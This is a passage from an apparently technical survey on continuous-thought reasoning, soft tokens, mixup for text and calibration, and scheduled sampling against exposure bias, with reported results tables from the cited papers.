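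The vector records which vertices the search has reached, but not how it reached them. For example, $t_2$ does not show whether the search reached 4 through 2 or through 3. The missing path doesn't matter for reachability, where only the destination matters, but it would matter in a problem whose facts have to stay together. Suppose that either $x=2$ and $y=3$, or $x=3$ and $y=2$. An equal blend of the tokens for both cases contains $x$, $y$, 2 and 3, but no longer shows which number belongs to which letter. Giving each complete case its own embedding would solve this, but would require many more embeddings.

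### Steps saved over written reasoning

For a graph with $n$ vertices, Zhu and colleagues compare their $D$ continuous steps with $O(n^2)$ steps for discrete reasoning in a constant-depth transformer. The discrete figure comes from William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal's method, which is the best known but isn't a proved minimum. Zhu and colleagues list a lower bound on discrete steps as future work.

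Others have proved lower bounds for restricted models of a transformer. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, assume that each attention head attends to a single position, and prove that the length of written reasoning about reachability must then grow at least linearly with the size of the input. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, limit how much information can pass from earlier to later positions at each step, and prove that the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least linearly with the number of edges. They also found that the length of GPT-5.2's reasoning on the task grew about linearly.

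These bounds support the claimed advantage but don't prove it for the transformers in the construction. The construction's second layer averages over every edge that leaves the reached set, which neither restricted model allows. A fair comparison would give the discrete reasoner the same attention. The size of the saving also depends on the graph. A single chain of $n$ vertices has $n-1$ edges and a diameter of $n-1$, so continuous search has no branches to explore in parallel.

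*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) extends the comparison to other computations. It proves that written reasoning can carry out a computation one operation at a time, while hidden-state feedback can carry out a whole layer of independent operations in each step. Adding eight numbers in pairs, for example, takes seven additions but only three layers. If the number of steps may grow only as a power of $\log n$, where $n$ is the input size, hidden-state feedback can solve problems that written reasoning can't, assuming a standard conjecture about circuits. But the network needs more parameters as the number of operations grows, and the proof allows a different network for each input size. When written reasoning samples tokens at random, it can draw from some distributions that deterministic hidden-state feedback can't represent.

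### How training can keep several candidates alive

Each training example for reachability normally shows only one correct path, yet small trained models keep other branches in their vectors too. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, explain this by reducing the second layer to a single number, the *index-matching logit* $\mu$. It controls how strongly a thought attends to edges whose source it already contains. If the current thought has $K$ vertices with equal weights $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{K}$, the score of vertex $v$ in the next thought is

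$$\xi_v = \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{1}[v \in V_c] + \mu\, d_v\big),$$

where $d_v$ is the number of edges into $v$ from $V_c$. At $\mu = 0$ the model can't tell a newly reachable vertex from an unreachable one. If $\mu$ is very large, the vertex with the most incoming edges takes nearly all the probability.

Training raises the probability of the next vertex on the demonstrated path, $p$. With infinitely small training steps,

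$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} \;\propto\; d_p - \sum_v P_\mu(v)\, d_v,$$

where $P_\mu$ is the softmax of the scores. The sum is the average number of incoming edges under the model's own prediction, and it increases with $\mu$. Growth stops when this average equals $d_p$. If some other vertex has more incoming edges than the correct one, this happens at a finite $\mu$. If no vertex has more, $\mu$ grows without limit.

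In the six-vertex graph, $t_1$ contains vertices 1, 2 and 3. The correct next vertex is 5, which has one incoming edge, while vertex 4 has two. The average starts at 0.79 and reaches 1 at $\mu \approx 0.89$, where training settles. The model then gives vertex 4 a probability of 21% and vertex 5 a probability of 13%. At $\mu = 10$ these would be 98.6% and 0.3%, nearly eliminating the correct branch. The number of incoming edges is only weak evidence about which vertex leads to the answer, so a model that relied on it heavily would often be wrong on the demonstrated paths. The training loss penalises such errors, which keeps $\mu$ small.

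A companion theorem shows that for any positive $\mu$, the next thought puts positive weight on every vertex in $V_{c+1}$ and none on any other. The correct vertex doesn't need to have the largest weight. In the example, the correct vertex, 5, has a weight of 0.255 after rescaling to length 1, the lowest of the five, while vertices 2 and 3 each have 0.544. In the answer stage, the model learns to add a bonus to the scores of both candidates. If it trained on this graph alone, the bonus would settle at 0.544 on the same scale as these weights. Vertex 5 would then score 0.80, and no other vertex would score above 0.544.

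If the correct vertex has fewer incoming edges than the starting average, $\mu$ becomes negative and the expansion theorem no longer applies, even if $\mu$ is finite. Letting $\mu$ grow without limit also doesn't always eliminate branches. In a tree, every vertex except the root has exactly one incoming edge, so a large $\mu$ favours none of the new vertices over the others.

Whether $\mu$ stays bounded also depends on the loss. A loss that rewards the total probability of all reachable vertices makes $\mu$ grow without limit, because the loss doesn't depend on how that probability is divided among them. Training on one path at a time keeps $\mu$ bounded under the condition above.

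Zhu and colleagues tested the prediction in a two-layer model that reached 96.2% accuracy. They measured how much more strongly the model attended to edges at the search frontier than to other edges. The difference in attention scores levelled off at around 60 after about 125 passes through the data, but kept rising under a variant of the total-probability loss. This agrees with the theory on whether $\mu$ is bounded, but doesn't show how evenly the newly reached vertices share the weight. The expansion also continued for a third and fourth thought, even though the model had trained to produce only two.

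The proof uses a simplified network, with linear attention in place of softmax and no feed-forward filter in the second layer. It assumes that the first layer has already learned to copy edges and that embeddings are again perpendicular. All vertices share the same $\mu$, which the paper justifies by randomly relabelling the vertices during training. Each stage starts from a thought with equal weights, although the formula above produces unequal ones and the simplified network has no filter to even them out.

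### The capacity of true soft tokens

Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, study soft tokens in the strict sense. Their main task is to put a plus or minus sign in front of each number in a list to get the smallest total that isn't negative. For 2, 1 and 4 the answer is $-2-1+4=1$. The partial sum is 2 or −2 after the first number, and −3, −1, 1 or 3 after the second. A soft token can average the embeddings of all the partial sums at each step, so the model can wait until the end to choose among them.

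The paper proves that a one-layer transformer can solve the task this way, with an embedding of $2^{n+1} + n + 2$ dimensions for $n$ numbers. Four numbers need 38 dimensions, and twenty need more than two million. To try every combination, this construction uses exponentially many dimensions instead of extra steps.

Other tasks may need much less width. To reliably recover which $B$ of $v$ candidates are in a blend, the embedding dimension must grow at least as fast as $B\log(v/B)$, because every possible set of $B$ candidates needs a distinguishable vector. Identifying ten of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens takes about 134 bits, compared with about 16 for a single token. GPT-2's 768 dimensions might therefore be enough to identify a small set of tokens, even though they can't determine an arbitrary distribution over the whole vocabulary.

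Gozeten and colleagues trained small two-layer models on lists of four numbers, which have 16 possible sign patterns. They varied how many of those patterns the training targets blended together:

| Patterns blended | Accuracy, 16 dimensions | 24 dimensions | 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (discrete) | 55.5% | 70.4% | 84.9% |
| 4 | 64.2% | 88.3% | 99.0% |
| 8 | 67.4% | 95.8% | 99.1% |
| 16 | 55.3% | 96.6% | 98.9% |

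With 16 dimensions, blending all the patterns was no better than following one, and blending eight worked best. With 32, every blend was nearly perfect. This is what we would expect if a narrow vector can't keep many candidates apart.

The paper also compares soft tokens with repeated sampling. It assumes that the next prediction depends only on the question and the last token, and that the output for a blend of tokens is the same blend of their separate outputs. In the six-vertex graph, a search that picks edges at random ends at vertex 4 with probability 75% and at vertex 5 with probability 25%. Under these assumptions, a single run with soft tokens computes both probabilities exactly. Discrete reasoning reaches only one endpoint per run, so it would need about 75 runs to estimate them with a standard error of five percentage points. Averaging $K$ sampled tokens at each step reduces the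 number of runs needed by a factor of about $K$.

All these methods have the same expected distribution over answers. The soft token removes sampling noise, much as a majority vote over many written solutions does, but it doesn't improve a poor distribution. Soft Thinking uses the same assumption about blends as an approximation, and that approximation fitted poorly in the diffusion models that Kawamura and colleagues tested.

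### From suitable weights to trained models

A construction shows that some setting of the weights solves a task, but ordinary training may settle on a different one. The evidence that training finds a similar solution comes from very small models. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch on reachability questions that take three or four steps, and it was almost always right. With written reasoning, a two-layer model solved about 75% of the questions and a twelve-layer model solved 83%, where guessing would give 50%. The learned vectors gave more weight to reachable vertices than to unreachable ones, as the lemma predicts, but they didn't weight all reachable vertices equally. They favoured the most recently reached vertices, especially those on the correct path.

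This training introduced the continuous thoughts one at a time and supervised each stage with a correct path, which isn't always available. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) points out that each added continuous thought deepens the computation that gradients must pass back through. Its alternative supervises only the final answer and makes the reachability problems gradually harder.

The constructions also give every vertex its own embedding, perpendicular to all the others. This requires at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, which is far more dimensions than GPT-2 has. Zhu and colleagues suggest that nearly perpendicular vectors would need fewer dimensions, but the filter would then have to remove the overlap between them as well as stray attention.

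Later theory has mostly addressed the same problem. *Unrolled Flow Models for Reasoning* (2026), for example, constructs another two-layer transformer for reachability, which needs a number of steps equal to the distance in the graph. Searching a graph or a list of sums suits superposition unusually well, because the candidates don't interact until the end, when the model can identify the right one. Little of this theory covers large models already trained on ordinary text, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found signs of superposition only in models trained from scratch.

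## Training on blends of two examples

Researchers have tested mixup on text since 2019, mostly on classifiers far smaller than current language models. Mixup usually raised accuracy when labelled examples were scarce and made little difference when they were plentiful. It also reduced overconfidence, though experiments on images suggest that much of this benefit came from blending the labels rather than the inputs.

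### Blending words, sentences and hidden layers

wordMixup averages the word embeddings of two sentences position by position. Guo and colleagues also proposed senMixup, which runs each sentence through the network separately and averages the two vectors that come out just before the final classification layer. If $f$ is the network up to that point, then

$$\tilde h = \lambda f(a) + (1-\lambda) f(b).$$

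With senMixup, every layer below the last processes only real sentences. The last layer, the classifier, is linear, so the scores for a blend are exactly the blend of the two sentences' scores. senMixup therefore changes the training loss without feeding the network soft tokens.

The team tested both methods on five sentence-classification tasks, using two kinds of network that predate transformers. These are the accuracies for the recurrent network, an LSTM:

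| Task | LSTM alone | wordMixup | senMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, six types of question | 86.5% | 90.5% | 89.4% |
| SST-1, film reviews in five grades | 45.9% | 48.2% | 48.3% |
| SST-2, film reviews in two grades | 84.4% | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| Subj, subjective or objective | 90.9% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| MR, film reviews in two grades | 77.2% | 78.0% | 77.9% |

Neither blending the words nor blending the finished sentence vectors was consistently better. Both methods also helped the other network, a convolutional one, on most tasks. The exception was SST-2 with word embeddings kept fixed during training, where wordMixup lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 77.5% with random embeddings and from 85.7% to 84.5% with pretrained ones.

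In *MixText*, Chen, Yang and Yang (2020) moved the blending into the middle of the network. Their method, TMix, uses BERT, a transformer with 12 layers. The two sentences pass separately through the lower layers, TMix averages their internal vectors at layer $m$, and the remaining layers process the blend. For each batch, TMix picks $m$ at random from layers 7, 9 and 12, because earlier work had found that these layers represent both syntax and meaning.

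TMix also replaces $\lambda$ with the larger of $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, so that the first sentence makes up at least half of the blend. This matters in MixText, the full training method, which blends labelled sentences with unlabelled ones. MixText guesses the missing labels by averaging the model's predictions for a sentence and its paraphrases, which are made by translating the sentence into German or Russian and back. Chen and colleagues report that MixText beat earlier methods of learning from unlabelled text, especially when labelled examples were very scarce.

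*MixUp Training Leads to Reduced Overfitting and Improved Calibration* (Zhang and Vaidya, 2021) compares three places to blend examples in BERT. Input mixup blends the token embeddings, as wordMixup does. CLS mixup blends the final vectors that summarise each sentence, as senMixup does. Manifold mixup blends at a layer picked at random for each batch, as TMix does.

### Unequal lengths and blends that match no sentence

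Software can resize two photographs to the same dimensions, but sentences vary in length. If we blend a five-word review equally with a twenty-word one, fifteen positions contain words from only the longer review, yet the label still gives each review half the weight.

The choice of padding can strongly affect accuracy. Zhang and Vaidya trained BERT with input mixup on 64 film reviews. Padding each pair to the length of its longer sentence with BERT's separator token gave 82.0% accuracy. Padding every sentence to the length of the longest in the dataset with the same token gave 69.2%, and using no padding gave 78.4%.

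Words in the same position can also play different roles. Blending "the plot never drags" with "I regret watching this" averages *plot* with *regret* and *never* with *watching*, and the result doesn't correspond to any real sentence. The damage may be small for sentiment, which a model can often judge from which words are present, but judging grammar depends on how the words fit together. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, ordinary fine-tuning scored 52.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Input mixup scored 50.8 and manifold mixup 51.0, while CLS mixup, which leaves the sentences intact, scored 52.8. The standard errors were between 0.6 and 1.0, so the evidence for a drop is only suggestive.

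In *inversedMixup*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned blends back into text. They trained a small adaptor to convert BERT's sentence vectors into inputs from which LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct could reconstruct the original sentence. They then blended two sentence vectors and had LLaMA write out the result.

One equal blend combined a question about the state where the Battle of Bighorn took place (a location question) with "What do you call a newborn kangaroo?" (an entity question). The result was a question about the name of a four-legged animal in North America, which is an entity question. Another combined "What is the Milky Way?" (description) with "What year was Mercury discovered?" (number) and produced "What is the name of this planet?", which is neither a description nor a number question. Even a 90/10 blend sometimes produced a question of a third type. Researchers call this kind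 of mismatch *manifold intrusion*, which means that the blend lands among real examples whose label differs from the blended one.

The team also had GPT-4o check 100 of these sentences, and mismatches were rarer in more lopsided blends. But the decoding may create some of the mismatches. A language model tends to write fluent questions, which usually have one type, so an ambiguous vector can be decoded as a question of one clear type. The examples show that a 50/50 label fits the decoded sentence badly, but they don't show that the classifier learned something false from the blend.

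### Calibration of text classifiers

*On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019) measured how mixup affects confidence, mostly on images but also on three text datasets: TREC, MR and the longer IMDb film reviews. For text, the researchers blended the embeddings of two texts and trained a convolutional classifier that started from pretrained word embeddings. Mixup improved calibration on all three.

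Calibration error counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so the team also used an overconfidence error, which includes only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy:

$$\text{OE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\;\text{conf}_m\,\max(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m,\,0)$$

For Pavlovic's nine example predictions, this gives an error of 0.063, nearly all of it from the top bin. Mixup reduced this kind of error on all three text datasets too.

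Zhang and Vaidya's BERT experiments covered more tasks. RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another, and BoolQ asks yes/no questions about a passage. The table gives expected calibration error in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Training examples | Ordinary | CLS mixup | Input mixup | Manifold mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, film reviews | 25,000 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
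| IMDb, film reviews | 32 | 29.0 | 21.0 | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| AG News, topics | 120,000 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| AG News, topics | 32 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| CoLA, grammar | 8,551 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 10.1 | 9.0 |
| RTE, inference | 2,491 | 27.6 | 20.8 | – | – |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | 9,427 | 24.8 | 21.8 | – | – |

Ordinary fine-tuning on 32 film reviews produced a model that was right 68.2% of the time, with a calibration error of 29.0. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 97%. Manifold mixup reduced the calibration error to 3.4, below that of the ordinary model trained on all 25,000 reviews. But the manifold mixup model was right only 72.3% of the time, against 91.8% for the model trained on the full dataset, so it was less useful despite being better calibrated.

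On the full film review and news topic datasets, accuracy barely changed. Test loss changed much more, falling from 0.61 to 0.27 on IMDb with manifold mixup, because the model made fewer confident mistakes.

CLS mixup improved calibration on every task even though BERT itself processed only real sentences, so blended tokens aren't necessary for the benefit. They may still add to it, since input mixup did far better than CLS mixup with 32 film reviews. The study had no condition with blended inputs and unblended labels, which would have separated the effect of blending inputs from that of blending labels.

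### Blending the inputs but not the labels

Thulasidasan and colleagues ran that comparison on images. They blended pairs of pictures but gave each blend the single label of the class it was closer to, so the model still trained on new pictures but never on an uncertain label. The calibration benefit disappeared across several datasets and networks. The team concluded that training on hard labels is one cause of overconfidence.

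The earlier case of two points, at $x=1$ and $x=-1$ with score $wx$, shows how this can happen. If every blend takes the label of the nearer point, blends to the right of zero belong to class 1 and those to the left belong to class 0, so a steeper score always fits the labels better. The average loss is 0.40 at $w=1$, 0.11 at $w=4$ and 0.04 at $w=10$, so training pushes the model towards complete certainty, as it does without mixup. With blended labels, the loss was lowest at $w \approx 3.5$.

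If the image result also holds for language models, methods that change only the input, such as Soft Teacher Forcing and NEFTune, won't make models better calibrated just by making the input less definite.

The effect of blending examples in image training may carry over only partly to language models. Each training image has one label, but the same opening words can have many continuations, so hard targets can still teach a language model to spread its probability over several tokens. Fine-tuning is closer to the image case, because the model sees a small set of fixed answers several times.

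A later image experiment also found some benefit from blended inputs alone. Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, trained networks on two standard sets of small pictures, with 10 and 100 classes. The mixing ratio again came from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution, uniform at $\alpha=1$ and mostly lopsided at $\alpha=0.1$. The calibration errors, in percent, were:

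| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.65 | 13.00 |
| Blended inputs, hard labels, $\alpha=1$ | 1.92 | 9.90 |
| Blended inputs, hard labels, $\alpha=0.1$ | 2.74 | 8.09 |
| Full mixup, $\alpha=1$ | 12.30 | 11.92 |
| Full mixup, $\alpha=0.1$ | 2.02 | 3.06 |

Blending the inputs alone cut the error by a quarter to a half in these settings. Blending the labels as well changed the error more, in either direction. On CIFAR-100 the lopsided blends reduced it by more than three quarters, while uniform mixing on CIFAR-10 more than tripled it. Thulasidasan and colleagues had seen the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with another network. The error fell from 2.3% to 1.9% at $\alpha=0.4$ but rose to 10% at $\alpha=1$, because the model had become underconfident.

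### Temperature scaling as a rival

Temperature scaling also corrects overconfidence, and it takes less compute than mixup because it requires no retraining. It divides all of a trained model's scores by one number, chosen on held-out data, so the highest-scoring answer stays the same. If calibration is the only goal, mixup is worth using only if it gives better calibration than an ordinary model with temperature scaling.

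Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, found that it often doesn't. Bouniot and colleagues' figures for a larger network agree:

| Dataset | Ordinary | Mixup | Ordinary after scaling | Mixup after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.30 | 2.20 | 0.58 | 1.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.33 | 5.77 | 1.82 | 2.58 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 4.03 | 5.49 | 1.62 | 1.93 |

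Mixup was ahead on the first two datasets at the start but behind on all three by the end. Wang and colleagues think this is because mixup shrinks the labels, which penalises confidence in general. If that brings easy and hard examples closer to the same confidence, a single temperature can't separate them again. To fix this, they recover the network's outputs for the unblended pictures and train those outputs on hard labels.

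The calibration theorem of Zhang and colleagues doesn't resolve this objection. In their Gaussian model, the predicted log odds are too large by a constant factor, and temperature scaling removes exactly this error.

*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) reports the opposite result. In its tests, which included images with deliberately wrong labels, temperature scaling helped ordinary models but left them less well calibrated than models trained with mixup. The paper notes that earlier studies had also used weight decay and other forms of augmentation, which affect calibration too. Overlapping classes could also favour mixup, because a model that has memorised noisy labels may be badly overconfident where the classes overlap and about right elsewhere. A single temperature can't fix the overconfidence without making the model underconfident elsewhere.

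Mixup can also cause problems when combined with an *ensemble*, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models. Averaging usually reduces overconfidence. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) found that adding mixup to three kinds of ensemble consistently worsened calibration, because both techniques lower confidence. Its solution was to apply mixup only to the classes on which the model was overconfident.

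### When straight lines misfit the data

Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2021) found that calibration can get worse when straight-line blends don't reflect the shape of the data, according to *SAMix* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025).

Bouniot and colleagues relate the problem to distance. For two classes whose distributions are a distance $W$ apart, in a space where no two points are more than $R$ apart, they prove that

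$$P(\text{wrong label}) \;\ge\; \frac{\min(\lambda,\,1-\lambda)}{R}\; W.$$

Equal blends of distant classes are therefore the riskiest. In a test of this claim, an ordinary classifier labelled 10,000 blended pictures. It assigned the label of either original picture less often as the distance between the two originals grew. In a training experiment, blending only the closer half of the possible pairs gave better calibration than blending only the more distant half.

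The team's own method blends similar pairs more evenly than distant ones. After temperature scaling, its calibration errors on the three datasets above were 0.47, 1.11 and 1.06, all lower than the ordinary model's. So mixup's disadvantage after scaling seems to depend at least partly on which pairs it blends evenly.

Distance is harder to interpret for text. Two sentences that differ only by a *not* can have similar embeddings but opposite labels, so avoiding distant pairs wouldn't prevent a misleading blend of them.

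### Corrupted and unfamiliar inputs

The calibration of pretrained transformers deteriorates substantially when test text differs from training text, as Shrey Desai and Greg Durrett found in 2020. Bouniot and colleagues measured what mixup does under this kind of shift, though with pictures. They trained on clean images and tested on versions with added noise, blur and other corruptions:

| Test set | Ordinary accuracy | Mixup accuracy | Ordinary calibration error | Mixup calibration error |
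|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 72.4% | 77.5% | 21.8% | 14.3% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 48.0% | 53.2% | 32.0% | 17.7% |

Mixup helped on both measures, but the models remained far more confident than they should have been.

Thulasidasan and colleagues measured how often a model was more confident about a picture from one of its training classes than about an input from none of them, where guessing gives 50%. Mixup raised the figure from 80.6% to 83.3% for pictures of unseen classes, and from 73.3% to 95.9% for random noise. Temperature scaling scored only 56.2% and 54.2%, because it lowered confidence on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. This experiment used one network and one training set.

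These results are weak evidence about attacks that swap words, because blur and noise change many pixels slightly, while swapping a word replaces its entire embedding.

### The shape of the last layer

Mixup also changes how a network arranges its examples internally. Late in ordinary training, image classifiers undergo *neural collapse*, in which the last-layer vectors of examples in the same class converge on nearly the same point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. For three classes, these points form an equilateral triangle, with an angle of 120° between the lines from the centre to any two of them. For ten classes, the angle is about 96°.

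In *Pushing Boundaries*, Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024) examined this arrangement in a convolutional network and a vision transformer, on three image datasets. They plotted the last-layer vectors of blended training pictures, three classes at a time. In networks trained with mixup, a blend of two pictures from the same class landed at that class's corner, whatever the ratio. Blends of different classes formed narrow channels along the decision boundary, with the most even blends in the middle. In networks trained without mixup, blended pictures gathered only loosely around the corners, and the space between them was noisy.

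With cross-entropy, the blends weren't simple averages of the class points, though they were when the team trained with squared error instead. The softmax function may explain this. To output 70/30, two classes' scores must differ by 0.85, while 90/10 needs a difference of 2.2 and 99/1 needs 4.6. The same change in proportions therefore moves the vector least when the blend is nearly even, which would crowd the points towards the middle. The team saw this crowding in its plots.

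The vision transformer formed this arrangement layer by layer. When a picture contained only a little of a second class, the early layers moved its summary vector towards the main class, and the second class affected the vector only in deeper layers.

Fisher and colleagues use this geometry to explain calibration. As a blend becomes more even, its vector moves closer to the boundary and the model's confidence falls. A small random shift is also more likely to push a vector across the boundary when it is close, so accuracy falls too. If unfamiliar test pictures resemble slightly shifted blends, confidence and accuracy should fall together on them.

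The geometry explains why confidence and accuracy would move in the same direction, but good calibration requires them to fall by the same amount. The geometry doesn't guarantee that, and with strong mixup on CIFAR-10, confidence fell too far. The plots also cover only images, so they don't show whether language models form similar channels between tokens.

### From small classifiers to large language models

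*MDIT* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2025) applied mixup to instruction tuning, which trains a language model on examples of requests and good responses. The method blends examples from different tasks (general questions, school mathematics and programming), pairing those of similar length to limit the padding problem. At every position, the input is a blend of two tokens and the target is a blend of the two next tokens. If one response continues with *Paris* and the other with *42*, the model is trained to divide its probability between them in the blend's ratio. The ratios were drawn from a Beta(8,8) distribution, so most blends were between about 38/62 and 62/38.

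The team fine-tuned Llama 2 models of up to 13 billion parameters. The most direct comparison used the 7-billion-parameter model with different amounts of original data, and averaged its scores on four tests of science questions, mathematics and programming:

| Original examples | Ordinary tuning | With blends added |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 20,000 | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| 40,000 | 28.4% | 29.1% |
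| 80,000 | 29.5% | 30.4% |

The average score rose every time, by 0.8 to 1.6 points, but results on individual tests were mixed. With 80,000 examples, the mathematics score rose from 30.5% to 31.8%, while the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, fell from 24.4% to 22.6%, a difference of three problems. The paper gives one figure per setting, without error bars. The blends also increased the amount of training data, and the paper did not compare them with random noise, which NEFTune had already shown to be effective in instruction tuning. The gains may therefore come partly from extra training or from disturbing the inputs in general. Adding more than two blends per pair made the results worse.

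Kong and colleagues returned to classification in 2026, using the large language model to produce training data for BERT. Since their decoded sentences often didn't fit the blended labels, they had the language model assign each sentence a single label of its own. Then they trained BERT on the original and new sentences together. They compared this with plain mixup over ten runs:

| Training data | BERT alone | Plain mixup | inversedMixup |
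|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo topics, one example per class | 47.7% | 51.6% | 54.9% |
| Yahoo topics, full training set | 69.1% | 67.9% | 70.3% |
| TREC, one example per class | 36.8% | 37.7% | 41.6% |
| TREC, full training set | 96.0% | 95.7% | 96.5% |
| AG News, one example per class | 70.1% | 76.4% | 77.7% |
| AG News, full training set | 90.0% | 89.0% | 89.7% |

Plain mixup helped when each class had one example but slightly reduced accuracy on all three full training sets. inversedMixup did better than plain mixup throughout the table, although only five of the nine comparisons with small training sets were statistically significant.

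Because inversedMixup assigns hard labels, it also gives up mixup's soft labels, which mattered most for calibration in the image experiments. A decoded sentence with a correct label may be better training material than a vector with a doubtful one, and the accuracy figures support this. But accuracy alone doesn't measure whether BERT also becomes more overconfident.

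## Training on blends of the true token and the model's guess

Researchers can replace the true tokens of a training example with the model's own predictions, or blend the two, whereas mixup blends two unrelated examples. They usually do this to reduce exposure bias, which arises because a model trained with teacher forcing sees only correct text during training but later has to continue from its own mistakes. Replacing true tokens outright has helped some models and damaged others. Blending has been safer, and its newest version, Soft Teacher Forcing, raised accuracy on school mathematics problems for all seven models tested.

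### How much exposure bias matters

Errors add up even without exposure bias. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Exposure bias would make this worse, because each mistake would make the next more likely. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026), a position paper, calls exposure bias a structural gap in ordinary fine-tuning and cites theory in which the bound on total error grows faster than linearly.

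The evidence that exposure bias is a serious problem is mixed. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had a transformer trained on Wikipedia continue both real text and text it had written itself. The ratio between the two BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human-written text, stayed between 0.998 and 1.003. Serious exposure bias should have made the model continue the real text much better. Even when the team shuffled the words of a real opening, the intact version scored only 6% to 10% higher.

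Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a much larger effect on a task with one right answer. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked for a running total as the words came up. They edited the conversation to control how many earlier totals were wrong. The more wrong totals there were, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though an update counted as correct if it followed from the previous total. Larger models were no less affected. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models stayed accurate on a simpler count, which only adds one each time, under conditions where they failed at this running total.

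Sinha and colleagues suggest that models make more errors when their context already contains errors because they learned to predict the most likely continuation. A page with several wrong sums probably contains more of them, so a perfect predictor of text would behave the same way. The effect may therefore not be exposure bias in the strict sense. It didn't appear in models that reasoned in writing before each answer.

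### Scheduled sampling

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* uses a weighted coin toss at every token to choose between the true previous token and the model's own prediction. The probability $\epsilon$ of using the true one starts near 1, because an untrained model's predictions are useless, and then falls. One schedule sets it at step $i$ to

$$\epsilon_i = \frac{k}{k + \exp(i/k)}.$$

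With $k = 1000$, it is about 99% after 2,300 steps, 50% after 6,900 and 1% after 11,500.

The paper's main test was writing captions for photographs. CIDEr, like BLEU, measures overlap with captions that people wrote:

| Previous words during training | BLEU | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Always true | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| Same schedule, but with random words | 29.2 | 90.9 |
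| Always the model's own | 11.2 | 49.7 |

Replacing true words with random ones produced about half of the gain in CIDEr and a fifth of the gain in BLEU, so some of the benefit came from disturbing the input. Training only on the model's own words gave far worse results. Choosing randomly between true and predicted words once per caption, instead of once per word, was about as bad, probably because errors in consecutive predicted words compound early in training.

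### Tracing an error back to its source

Goyal and colleagues illustrate a flaw in scheduled sampling with a translation. The correct version is "The cat purrs", but the model produces "The dog barks". Scheduled sampling feeds in *dog* and then raises the score of *purrs* after it, which teaches the model to write "The dog purrs". The original mistake was choosing *dog* over *cat*, but no gradient passes back through the choice of the top-scoring word, so the later error can't be used to correct that choice.

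Their solution, the *soft argmax*, replaces the top word with a weighted average of all the word embeddings:

$$\tilde e_i = \sum_v e_v\, \frac{\exp(a\, z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(a\, z_u)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of word $v$ at the previous step, and the sharpness $a$ is the inverse of the temperature. Suppose that *dog* scores 2.0, *cat* scores 1.8 and no other word matters:

| Sharpness $a$ | Weight on *dog* | Weight on *cat* | Rate at which *cat*'s weight rises with its score |
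|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | 1.05 |
| 50 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0.002 |

A sharp average resembles the input the model will receive in use, but almost no gradient passes back through it unless two scores are nearly tied. The team therefore also tried increasing the sharpness gradually during training.

They tested small recurrent networks on two tasks. In German named-entity recognition (labelling the names of people, places and organisations), the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 53.3 with teacher forcing to 54.8 with ordinary scheduled sampling and 56.3 with the soft argmax. In German–English translation, BLEU rose from 19.1 with teacher forcing to 19.9 with ordinary scheduled sampling and 20.6 with the best soft version, which also added random noise to the scores so that the average imitated a sampled word instead of the highest-scoring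 one.

Replacing every true token with a soft prediction still worked for named entity recognition but made translation training unstable. The team attributes this difference to the number of choices at each step, which was 10 labels for named entity recognition and 32,000 words for translation.

### Two passes for transformers

A recurrent network processes one token at a time, so training can replace a true token with the model's prediction before the next step. A transformer trains on all positions at once, and generating each token in turn would slow it down. *Scheduled Sampling for Transformers* (Mihaylova and Martins, 2019) therefore runs the network twice. In the first pass, the model reads the true translation and predicts the word at every position. The training code then replaces some of the true words with these predictions, and in the second pass the model learns to predict the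 true words from the altered sequence.

They compared several replacements on two translation tasks, with these BLEU scores:

| Replacement for a true word | German–English | Japanese–English |
|---|---|---|
| None (teacher forcing) | 29.62 | 19.46 |
| Top guess | 20.57 | 15.13 |
| Average of the top five guesses | 29.42 | 20.24 |
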